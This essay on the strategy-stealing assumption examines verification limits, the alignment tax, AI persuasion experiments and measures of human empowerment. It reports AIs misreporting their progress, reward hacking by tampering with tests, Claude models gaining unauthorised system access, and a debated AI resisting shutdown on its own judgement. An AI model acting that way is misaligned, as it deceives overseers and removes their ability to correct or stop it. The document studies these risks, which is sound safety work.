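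Christiano's assumption compares competing groups, while Hubinger's definition describes a single AI or training method, so the definition still applies if one AI dominates the world or if all AI systems are much alike. But it measures only how evenly a method serves different goals, not how well, so a method that scored zero bits for every goal would satisfy it perfectly. A company might well choose a method that gives 10 bits for one goal and 4 for another over one that gives 5 for each if its rivals had done the same.

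Hubinger also suggests including only goals that people might want an AI to pursue, which leaves out making paperclips. A method could serve every human goal equally well but serve the goal of making paperclips even better. People could then easily weigh profit against welfare, but they would fall behind an AI that pursued paperclips.

A commenter noticed another problem. Hubinger had suggested giving simple ways of behaving more weight than complicated ones in the ranked list. Behaviour that serves a complicated goal has to contain some description of that goal, so it is rare on such a list, and an AI with a complicated goal would score higher than an equally capable AI with a simple one. Hubinger agreed that the score should account for the length of the goal's description. The commenter's reasoning implies subtracting that length from the score. If profit took 1 bit to describe and welfare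 took 3, the corrected scores in the example would be 9 and 1, and the gap would grow from six bits to eight.

Another researcher asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. They could, and a person with no competitors probably should. In Hubinger's example, though, Pichai has competitors and might fall behind them if he waited.

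### What training can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives a reason to expect training to serve some goals better than others. It calls information accessible if people can check it during training, or if an AI that learns to report checkable facts would also report it correctly without further help. For example, people can check an AI's prediction of what someone will say next but not its claim about what that person is thinking, even though an AI that predicts the person's words well probably has a detailed picture of their thoughts.

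Some facts that people can't check may become accessible because an AI's skill at predicting things they can check carries over. For example, an AI that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day may also be right about the next month. Christiano calls this transfer "dicey" and says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He thinks it unlikely that an AI would start describing Alice's thoughts correctly by itself, because it would need extra machinery to turn its picture of them into words. If developers reward believable descriptions, the AI may instead learn to give whatever answers please them, as in the weather example.

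Strategy-stealing requires people to recognise a good plan as well as have one available. Suppose an unaligned AI has a plan that leads to many paperclips, and people have an equally effective plan that would lead to human flourishing. People are at a disadvantage if training can teach an AI to recognise the paperclip plan but not the other one. They need training to work for human flourishing in particular, whereas an unaligned AI could be dangerous with any ambitious long-run goal that training happens to work for.

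Suppose there are 100 possible long-run goals, human flourishing is one of them, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one of the other 99 is accessible is more than 99%, compared with 5% for human flourishing. Somebody would still have to build an AI with that other goal, on purpose or by accident, and Christiano treats how likely that is as a separate question.

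Christiano compares relying on checkable facts to running a company entirely by quick experiments on easily measured results. The company's code would become impossible to maintain and its customers would lose patience. It would do no useful research, struggle to hire, and get into trouble with regulators. He fears that people who manage AI this way would lose to rivals whose AI could take everything into account.

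The same problem affects the easier question of which plan would leave people in a good position next year. The answer depends on which technologies will matter, what is happening in politics, and whether anyone is manipulating the people involved. A plan can bring in easily counted money while leaking a vital secret or alienating an ally. Rivals could also offer deals with hidden drawbacks.

A reviewer of Christiano's essay doubted that any method could entirely remove the handicap of serving human goals. A paperclip maximiser thinks directly about paperclips and uses everything it knows. An AI that learns what a person would conclude after long thought has to think about the person first, which reduces its performance. Christiano hopes that a method for accessing inaccessible information would close the gap. The reviewer expected such a method to create either a new weakness for attackers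 to exploit or another disadvantage.

### Whether a deferential AI can plan as well

Wei Dai raised a similar doubt in 2019 about AI that defers to its user. Christiano answered that a user could simply ask for flexible influence. Dai replied that this was much broader than the requests in Christiano's earlier essays, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug in a program. People can trust an AI that does such things because they recognise each thing it does, but it cannot compete with a rival that plans decades ahead. Dai suspected that Christiano was thinking of narrow requests when he argued that his AI was safe, and of broad ones when he argued that it was competitive.

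Christiano said he had meant the narrow designs as steps in a training process in which people use AI assistants to train more capable successors. He added that corrigibility is about "short-term preferences-on-reflection". These are the preferences the user would have about the near future, for things like information, control and resources, after thinking them through.

Suppose Ruth's AI plans to buy her a disused harbour. She sees no point in it and would refuse if asked today. If she would approve after learning everything the AI knows about shipping, the purchase satisfies her preferences on reflection. The AI can therefore use strategies that Ruth would never have thought of.

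The phrase confused several readers, one of whom listed six ways a preference could be long or short. Another pointed out that people like the taste of junk food and avoid it only for their later health, so an AI that served short-term preferences might keep giving it to them. Christiano answered that people judge near-future events partly by what they lead to.

Dai's more serious objection was that Christiano's AI might not be corrigible in the narrower sense of letting people switch it off. An AI that follows preferences on reflection might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its user would really want it to keep running, and then resist when the user tried to switch it off. Christiano replied that such an AI would be corrigible only if people wanted that on reflection, and he acknowledged that they might not. He thought it might be wise to insist on corrigibility anyway, as a precaution.

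Dai then argued that, besides corrigibility, such an AI would have to learn how its user would reflect and whose reflection to follow. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said that the AI not trying to do so seemed the main way the scheme would fail.

Dai and Christiano left one of Dai's examples unresolved. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that it is taking all the best squares, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another AI that simply tries to win. Christiano thought a user who understood this would want their AI to gather whatever resources its rivals were gathering, and that the AI could act on that wish. He also said he wouldn't have time to continue.

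Dai and Christiano discussed this again in 2020 in the comments on *Inaccessible Information*. Dai asked whether the difficulty was that short-term preferences-on-reflection might themselves be inaccessible, and Christiano said yes. Those preferences depend on how good a situation really is, which people can't check. He added that if unaligned AIs recognise a valuable resource and aligned ones don't, developers have failed to build competitive aligned AI.

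They eventually agreed on where the problem lies, but not on whether anyone can solve it. Christiano's phrase explains how a deferential AI could keep up with its rivals. But once Ruth's AI buys harbours against her stated wishes, she can no longer judge it by whether it does what she asked.

### Evidence from work that people can and can't check

AI systems have made some of their biggest gains in work that a computer can check. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof, so people can rely on a result that none of them fully understands. Software is often nearly as easy to check. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a benchmark in which AI agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents can now complete tasks that would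 take people weeks.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In one of his examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. In another, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

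Improvement on checkable work doesn't prove that AI is bad at everything else. Researchers can measure performance only where a check exists, so the difficulty of checking that would hold AI back on other tasks also makes it hard to tell how well it does on them. In the invented example, nobody can measure the 4 bits for public welfare as precisely as the 10 bits for profit.

Tasks can also be hard to check in different ways. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares splitting tasks into easy and hard to check with splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader of that essay expected AI to take over tasks that are just expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. If so, AI may soon be able to help people gain the kinds of influence that an auditor could measure with enough time and money.

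Alignment research is itself one of the difficult cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely test whether a very capable AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they study substitutes such as honesty. If AI speeds up ordinary AI research more than it speeds up alignment research, the gap between what AI can do and what people can direct it to do will grow.

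In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes some of the gap from his own use of AI. He reports that the systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Those features often occur together, so his experience can't show which of them causes the trouble. A commenter replied that the systems don't set out to cover up their mistakes and will generally admit them when asked. Such admissions would help an evaluator who knew what to ask about.

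Greenblatt also finds that AI commonly cheats on very difficult tasks. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI earns a good score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by tampering with a test instead of writing a program that passes it. METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of that report, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR could count these cases because the tasks had checks that gave it some way to catch them. On tasks without checks, cheating might be more or less common, and nobody could count it.

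Hubinger reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that learning to hack rewards in real training environments also led models to misbehave seriously in other ways. But he thinks researchers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, because they could readily tell that those models were misaligned.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards, so the incidents provide little evidence of how often ordinary users would see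 such behaviour. But they do show models pursuing a goal they were given at the expense of more important limits.

### The cost of making AI do what people want

Even if developers can align AI, people may lose influence because of the alignment tax, which Carlsmith set aside. As with the resources used to keep people safe, a tax that slows their growth every year would do far more harm than a one-time tax.

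Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes other examples from Dario Amodei, who says that measures such as strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to a model called Mythos cost his company a great deal.

These are signs that safety involves tradeoffs, but they don't measure the alignment tax. Filters against biological weapons stop people from misusing AI, which is a different problem from an AI having the wrong goals. A company might also slow training to fix its security. To measure the tax, researchers would need to compare an aligned system with an unaligned one built from the same resources, and be sure which was which.

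Such a measurement would have to distinguish a one-time delay from a recurring one, which a report of a single delay can't do. Suppose the abilities of the best AI double every six months, and a developer loses six weeks to safety work. Its AI is then about 85% as capable as a rival's, and stays there if the delay isn't repeated. If the developer loses another six weeks every year, its AI is only about 45% as capable after five years.

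### What METR could and couldn't confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models the company had that summer, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Its reasons include Anthropic's experience with earlier models. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behaviour during tests weaker evidence.

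METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's review of this part of the report in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR says that nothing was removed and no conclusion changed.

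This is reassuring about 2026 but much less so about strategy-stealing. People will need AI at least as capable as their rivals' AI, so safety that comes from limited ability will disappear at about the point when they need to rely on alignment. In the review, outside experts couldn't rule out that Anthropic's models have bad goals, even with a long document written to persuade them, though they didn't show that the models do have such goals.

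METR's other reviews met similar difficulties, although they concern whether AI is able to automate research and development. In February, when the available tests had become too easy for the models, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

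Wider access didn't remove the doubt. Anthropic shared a good deal of private evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra thinks the difficulty is general, because companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models aligned or taught them to pass the tests.

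### How evaluators could choose the wrong plan

If evaluators can measure only some kinds of influence, such as wealth, they will tend to approve plans that do well on those kinds.

Suppose each plan has a measured and an unmeasured effect on people's influence, and both effects follow a bell curve across plans. The AI draws plans at random and proposes the one with the best measured effect. The table compares draws of 16 and 1,024 plans, which match the 4 and 10 bits of the earlier example. It gives average results in standard deviations above or below a typical plan. In the last column, the two effects tend to move in opposite directions, so a plan one standard deviation better than typical on the measured effect is, on average, half a standard deviation worse on the unmeasured one.

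| Plans the AI searches | Measured influence | Unmeasured influence, if unrelated | Unmeasured influence, if the two compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +1.8 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1,024 | +3.2 | 0 | −1.6 |

If the two effects are unrelated, a wider search doesn't improve the unmeasured one, and if they compete, it makes the unmeasured one worse. People still gain overall if a unit of each kind of influence matters equally, but they lose if the unmeasured kind matters more than twice as much. In that case, the stronger AI does more damage than the weaker one. An evaluator who saw only the second column would approve the stronger AI's plan with more confidence.

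Evaluators could ask another AI to judge the unmeasured effects. Companies already use AI to check AI, a practice researchers call a "tempting shortcut" in an MIT Sloan article. If both systems learned from the same kinds of checks, they may overlook the same things.

Closely inspecting a random sample of plans would help where the facts could be established, but only with a lot of work. Suppose an AI has proposed 100 plans, and ten of them hide a serious loss of influence. Inspecting five plans would find at least one of the ten about 42% of the time, and inspecting 20 would do so about 90% of the time. But even inspecting every plan wouldn't reveal the loss if the inspectors couldn't recognise it.

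Evaluators could also have the AI search less hard, for instance by choosing at random from the best tenth of plans instead of proposing the best one. That would limit the damage from a poor measure but give up some of the gains from a good one. An unaligned AI with an accessible goal has no reason to accept the same limit.

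## Whether people's later judgement stays their own

Evaluators who measure influence badly may approve a plan that reduces people's share, but a plan can also leave their share intact and change what they do with it. The retained-influence criterion relies on people choosing well later, so a rival who can shape those choices doesn't need to take any of their influence. If Ruth holds a tenth of the world's influence and someone talks her into spending it on paperclips, she still holds a tenth, but she is using it to further a paperclip maximiser's goal.

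### Persuasion as an attack and as a contest

Christiano lists persuasion twice among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. One worry is that people are vulnerable because they can be persuaded. Ruth's AI takes its aims from her, so anyone who changes what she wants also gains control of the AI and everything it manages. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on what any person wants. Ruth could defend herself by having her AI screen every message and visitor, but that would isolate her and let the AI control everything she heard.

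His other worry, which he takes more seriously, is that some values may be easier to talk people into than others, even if there is no attacker and everyone argues with equal skill.

In an invented case, 90% of people start with values A and 10% with values B. Each year 2% of A's holders convert to B, and 1% of B's holders convert to A. A loses its majority in the 41st year and eventually falls to a third of the population. If A had started with 99%, it would have lost its majority about five years later and fallen to the same third. The people who hold A can copy every method of persuasion the others use, but they still lose ground because their message appeals to fewer people.

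It isn't obvious that anyone should stop this. B may spread because it is right, which is the kind of change people wanted time to deliberate for, or because it is flattering or simple, in which case they are losing something. The conversion rates would look the same either way.

### The ten-second advertisement

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe an attack that would be very hard to notice. A brilliant marketer who wants paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement, and someone like Ruth watches it. Five years later she decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If we use her later judgement to decide which outcomes are good, this one is good, and her AI had no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

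Ruth's AI could have been truthful the whole time, since it only has to answer questions she already understands. It would correctly say that she watched an advertisement, that she wasn't hurt and that she was free to leave the room. But the advertisement led to her later love of paperclips through details of her brain that mean nothing to her. Thousands of small events affect what she will think in five years, and she treats them all as chance. The AI's answers don't help her tell chance from a clever plan that works for reasons she can't follow.

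Christiano, Cotra and Xu also imagine a virus that slowly changes someone's values while causing few symptoms. They don't ask the AI to report tiny machines sitting idle in a person's neurons. The most direct solution would be an AI that could tell whether something the person wouldn't approve of had influenced their decision. They doubt that the methods they studied could produce one, so they look for a defence that works even if nobody recognises the manipulation.

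### Comparing many possible futures

Their defence assumes that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully. Ruth could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand she had no strong preference among them. Her AI can predict what she would conclude after each one. If she comes to love paperclips in only a few of these futures, the AI should distrust that conclusion.

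Suppose a marketer chose one of 1,000 possible advertisements, and only that one would make Ruth love paperclips. Her AI is deciding whether to put her resources into paperclips or gardens, and the future Ruth who would result from each advertisement scores both plans from 0 to 100.

| Who scores the plans | Paperclips | Gardens |
|---|---|---|
| The Ruth who saw the marketer's advertisement | 100 | 10 |
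| Each of the other 999 | 5 | 80 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 5.1 | 79.9 |

If the AI listens only to the Ruth who exists, it makes paperclips, but if it uses the average across the 1,000 futures, it plants gardens, even though neither Ruth nor the AI has worked out what the advertisement did. With these scores, the marketer would have to persuade her in about 455 of those futures for paperclips to score higher on average.

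The AI would need to cap the scores, here at 100, or count each future as one vote. Otherwise a fanatical Ruth could give paperclips a score of 100,000 and raise their average to about 105 by herself.

The same rule would discount some good conclusions. In one future out of 1,000, Ruth might meet someone who makes her see that she has been treating her workers cruelly, and the average would give that insight as little weight as the love of paperclips.

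### Where the comparison breaks down

The result depends on which futures the AI compares. Suppose it varies only its own actions, such as which of 1,000 routes it recommends for Ruth's walk home. The marketer could put the advertisement on every route. Ruth would then love paperclips in all 1,000 futures, and the average would strongly favour paperclips. To avoid this, the AI must also consider what the marketer might have done instead.

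Questions about what would have happened otherwise are fairly easy when they concern the AI's own options, because it already predicts the result of each action before choosing one. They are much harder when they concern the options of other agents, including later copies of the AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it fairly plausible that this problem would remain unsolved even if researchers could get truthful answers to ordinary questions. They hadn't seen any other approach to alignment that needed such answers for similar reasons, so they couldn't tell whether existing work would help.

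The AI may also not know who is trying to influence Ruth, and it can't defend her if the possibility never occurs to it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think the AI would more likely know in general that such rivals exist, but be unable to work out any particular trick. They hope that the reasoning it uses to predict a rival's success would also let it predict what Ruth would have thought without the rival. They call this "plausible but far from certain".

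The last difficulty can arise without a rival. People are adapted to a particular mixture of air at a particular pressure. A slight change might do them no obvious harm but drive them mad too gradually for an outside observer to notice. An AI that considered 1,000 mixtures of air might find that people stayed sane in only ten of them. It would then conclude that careful thought properly leads to madness, and it would treat the ten sane cases as suspicious exceptions.

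The rare conclusion comes from an attack in the advertisement case, but here it comes from air, which people need in order to think. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would still presume in favour of the average, but let other arguments override it, such as that one situation is most like the environment people are adapted to. They reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would happen by default, because that may include manipulation by others. When the AI is unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. They expect this to be manageable because the problem doesn't involve an adversary.

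Similarity to the past is a less useful guide when an environment is both new and full of possible persuaders. People have no long history of talking to an AI for hours a day, so they have no safe, familiar amount to return to.

### How far AI can move people's opinions

Researchers have tested conversations that last a few minutes, mostly about politics, but nobody has tested an advertisement that takes effect five years later. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

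The most persuasive model in ordinary use, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by about 12 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and his co-authors estimate that combining the best model, instructions and training would shift views by 16 points, and by 26 among people who started out opposed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. These effects are large for a few minutes of conversation, but they are shifts on one issue, not the lifelong conversion in the advertisement case.

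Other results are more relevant to the marketer. A 200-word message, which resembles an advertisement more than a conversation does, moved people by 6 or 7 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so knowing Ruth well would not have helped today's models much. It helped more to have a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and the most advanced commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

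AI also persuades people better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Among people who were initially opposed, 48% were in favour after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. AI also raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

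The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. It seems to win mainly by supplying more information faster. Ruth's friends may therefore be unable to argue her out of something a rival's AI has told her, but her own AI could produce counterarguments just as fast. This supports Christiano's view that people can defend against persuasion, provided their AI detects it.

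### True claims and false ones

If AI could persuade people of the truth much more easily than of falsehoods, a rival with a bad case would be at a disadvantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the table gives the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

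| Version of GPT-4o | People | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, when the AI had no safeguards and was free to lie, it changed people's minds no more by arguing against a conspiracy theory than by arguing for it. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative. But very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

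Telling the AI to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracies by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes gave up and argued the other side. It could still mislead people by presenting selected true facts without their context. Ruth's AI would have trouble catching this by checking claims one at a time. In a fourth experiment with newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, while three competitors' models promoted them effectively.

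A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came immediately, and its author knew exactly which claims were false. The Ruth who watched the advertisement gets no such correction, because the advertisement made no false claims.

People may not notice by themselves that an adviser is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions and had an AI argue for a particular answer to five of them. In their third experiment, with 420 students, the AI finished by arguing against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. Students who learned the correct answer after every conversation gave in 67% of the time to an AI that had always been right before,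 and 21% of the time to one that had always been wrong. Students who never learned the answers gave in 38% of the time to the AI that had always been right and 48% of the time to the one that had always been wrong, which is not a statistically significant difference.

Jones and colleagues found that true claims had some advantage when people were already confident, but little or none otherwise. This is worrying for questions about values, because Ruth can't look up what she should do with a tenth of the world's influence the way a student can eventually look up the answer to a physics problem.

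### Whether some values spread more easily

These experiments are about facts and policies, so they don't show directly whether some values have an advantage. The way AI persuades gives a reason to expect smaller effects on values. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory that changed one feature of the AI's approach at a time. Announcing that the AI meant to persuade, halving the length of its replies, or replacing the conversation with a single message made little difference. The AI became substantially less persuasive only when it was forbidden to use evidence and factual arguments. Facts may do less to settle questions of value, such as whether people should care about galaxies they will never visit. In the political experiments, reframing an argument in moral terms did worse than simply telling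 the AI to be persuasive.

AI can nonetheless shift moral judgements. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone and discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later. People moved towards their chatbot's outlook, and the two chatbots had similar-sized effects. The change was still clear when people judged the dilemmas alone two weeks afterwards.

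The rule-based shift had faded a little by then, while the consequence-based shift had not faded significantly. This looks like the asymmetry that Christiano worries about, but the evidence is weak. Lyu and her co-authors tested each change separately, and finding that only one was significant doesn't show that the two changes differ.

Their second experiment, with 274 Americans, found a clearer difference between the effects of the two outlooks. The rule-based chatbot made people more attached to moral rules, which made them less willing to vote for any of 11 proposed policies, from compulsory organ donation to legal euthanasia. The consequence-based chatbot had no consistent effect on its users' votes. So two outlooks that are equally easy to spread can have very different political effects. However, all 11 policies were new proposals, and people who worry about breaking moral rules may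 simply be warier of change.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a scale of 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of acts they had rated above 5. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the first set of acts and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for the second, and both changes lasted at least two weeks.

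Strictness seems to have gained more, but this comparison is unreliable because the chatbot's direction depended on people's starting ratings, and only 26 of them had any act that it pushed towards strictness. People rated the persuading chatbot as no more convincing or likeable than a neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the influence. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

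Together, the experiments give fair support to Christiano's worry about persuasion as an attack, at least for moderate changes over weeks. They provide little evidence about his other worry. To test it, researchers would have to start with people who are undecided between two sets of values, have equally capable AIs argue for each, and see which side gains more, which none of these experiments did. For now, an evaluator has more reason to mark down a plan that makes one company's AI the only adviser most people consult than a plan that happens to favour some moral outlook. Several independent advisers could at least correct one another.

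### Values that change across generations

Values also change without anyone trying to change them, because people die and others inherit their influence. The people who ran the world in 1800 have no say in it now, and many of them would dislike what their successors do with it.

Christiano worries less about values changing between human generations than about AI, and there are good reasons to agree. Children share their parents' biology and grow up among people who hold their parents' values, while an AI whose training went wrong might end up with almost any goals. Human generations also change slowly. If each one kept 90% of what the previous one cared about, about 35% would remain after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. AI systems that drifted as much with each version, with a new version every six months, would lose the same share in five years.

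This reassurance could fail if technology changes too quickly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat the danger that strange environments will derail people's thinking as a general challenge for humanity, not a problem with alignment itself. They expect humanity to face it if accelerating technology puts people in very new conditions. If AI speeds up technology that much, a single generation could go through changes that once took ten, and children might get many of their values from AI systems.

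The retained-influence criterion doesn't measure any of this. If people hold 99% of influence in 2200, the plan passes, whatever they have come to want. Trying to keep today's values instead could preserve moral mistakes too. Most societies three centuries ago accepted slavery, and few people now wish their ancestors had locked in that view.

Comparing possible futures could also help show whether a new value is people's own. Opponents of slavery reached their view in many countries and for religious, political and personal reasons, so that view probably didn't depend on any one book or speech. A value that appeared only in futures where a particular company's AI had taught children would deserve much more suspicion.

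## Whether the effect of a plan on human influence can be measured

Even if people's later choices stay their own, a judge has to know how much influence a plan would leave them. The invented plans in earlier sections came with a figure, such as 95%, but real plans won't. Researchers have proposed several formulas that might supply one, but most tests so far have used very small simulated worlds.

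### Penalising changes in what an AI could do

Developers can easily give a robot the wrong goal, and it may do something irreversible before they notice. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a safeguard called attainable utility preservation. The robot gets some extra goals, which can be random, and pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. For an action *a*, the robot's adjusted reward is

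*R*(*a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(nothing)

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *Q*ᵢ is how well the robot could do on extra goal *i* from then on, "nothing" means standing still, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can reach its target quickly by shoving a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out, or more slowly by walking round it. The quick route earns 1 and the slow one 0.95. The robot also has three extra goals, and could score 10 on each if it stood still. Shoving the crate would change these scores to 4, 10 and 7, a total change of 9 out of 30. Walking round would change them to 9, 10 and 10, a total change of 1. If the penalty is the fraction changed multiplied by λ, and λ is 0.67, shoving is worth 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and walking round is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The robot therefore walks round the crate, although nobody told it that crates matter.

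The penalty covers gains as well as losses. A robot that disabled its off-switch would become better at pursuing almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent with the full method and a perfect model of its grid avoided all three and passed the other two tests, while a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents, using overseers' scores in place of the extra goals.

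This method is a poor fit for the retained-influence criterion. As Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, it measures what the robot could do, rather than what people could do. A robot might receive no penalty for locking Ruth out of a room that the robot never needed. The penalty also discourages an AI from gaining power, whereas Christiano's proposal requires an AI that gains power on people's behalf as fast as its rivals gain it for themselves.

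### Measuring what a person can do

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005, which can apply to a person as easily as to a robot. It is the largest amount of information that someone's actions could carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the person's action, *S*′ is the resulting state of the world, and *I* is the mutual information between the two, or how many bits someone would learn about one by seeing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions.

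Suppose Ruth stands in a hallway with four doors. If they lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If they all lead to the same room, it is zero. It is also zero if a machine sends her to a room at random whichever door she picks, because her choice makes no difference.

Empowerment doesn't mention goals. Turner and others defined power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) as the ability to achieve a wide variety of them, and argued that this gives sensible answers in some cases where empowerment doesn't. Heitzig and Potham built a measure for people on a similar idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal a person might have, an AI estimates the chance that the person would achieve it, allowing for their mistakes and for what other people do. It then calculates

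power = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving the goal)²

If the only goals are to reach the four rooms, and Ruth can reach any of them for certain, her power is again 2 bits. If every attempt failed half the time, the sum of the squared chances would be 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power would be zero. Squaring makes reliable options count for more. An AI using this measure has a reason not to offer Ruth a thousand doors, because she would often pick the wrong one.

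Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects the people with the lowest scores. With their standard setting, no gain to one person can make up for taking away another person's last yes-or-no choice. This would give some protection against a plan that keeps people's total influence the same but gives nearly all of it to a few.

### Training AI to empower people

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a simulation with a robot and a person who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, and learned only from changes in the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

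In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of empowerment to AI coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer who types something predictable is making no real choice, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer would have a decision to make. They didn't calculate empowerment directly.

In tests with a simulated programmer, this raised the rate of correct programs by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained only to continue the text. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the new assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%.

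These results are an encouraging sign that AI can help someone without guessing what they want. But they cover only 15 minutes of work on a practice problem, and nobody was competing with the programmer.

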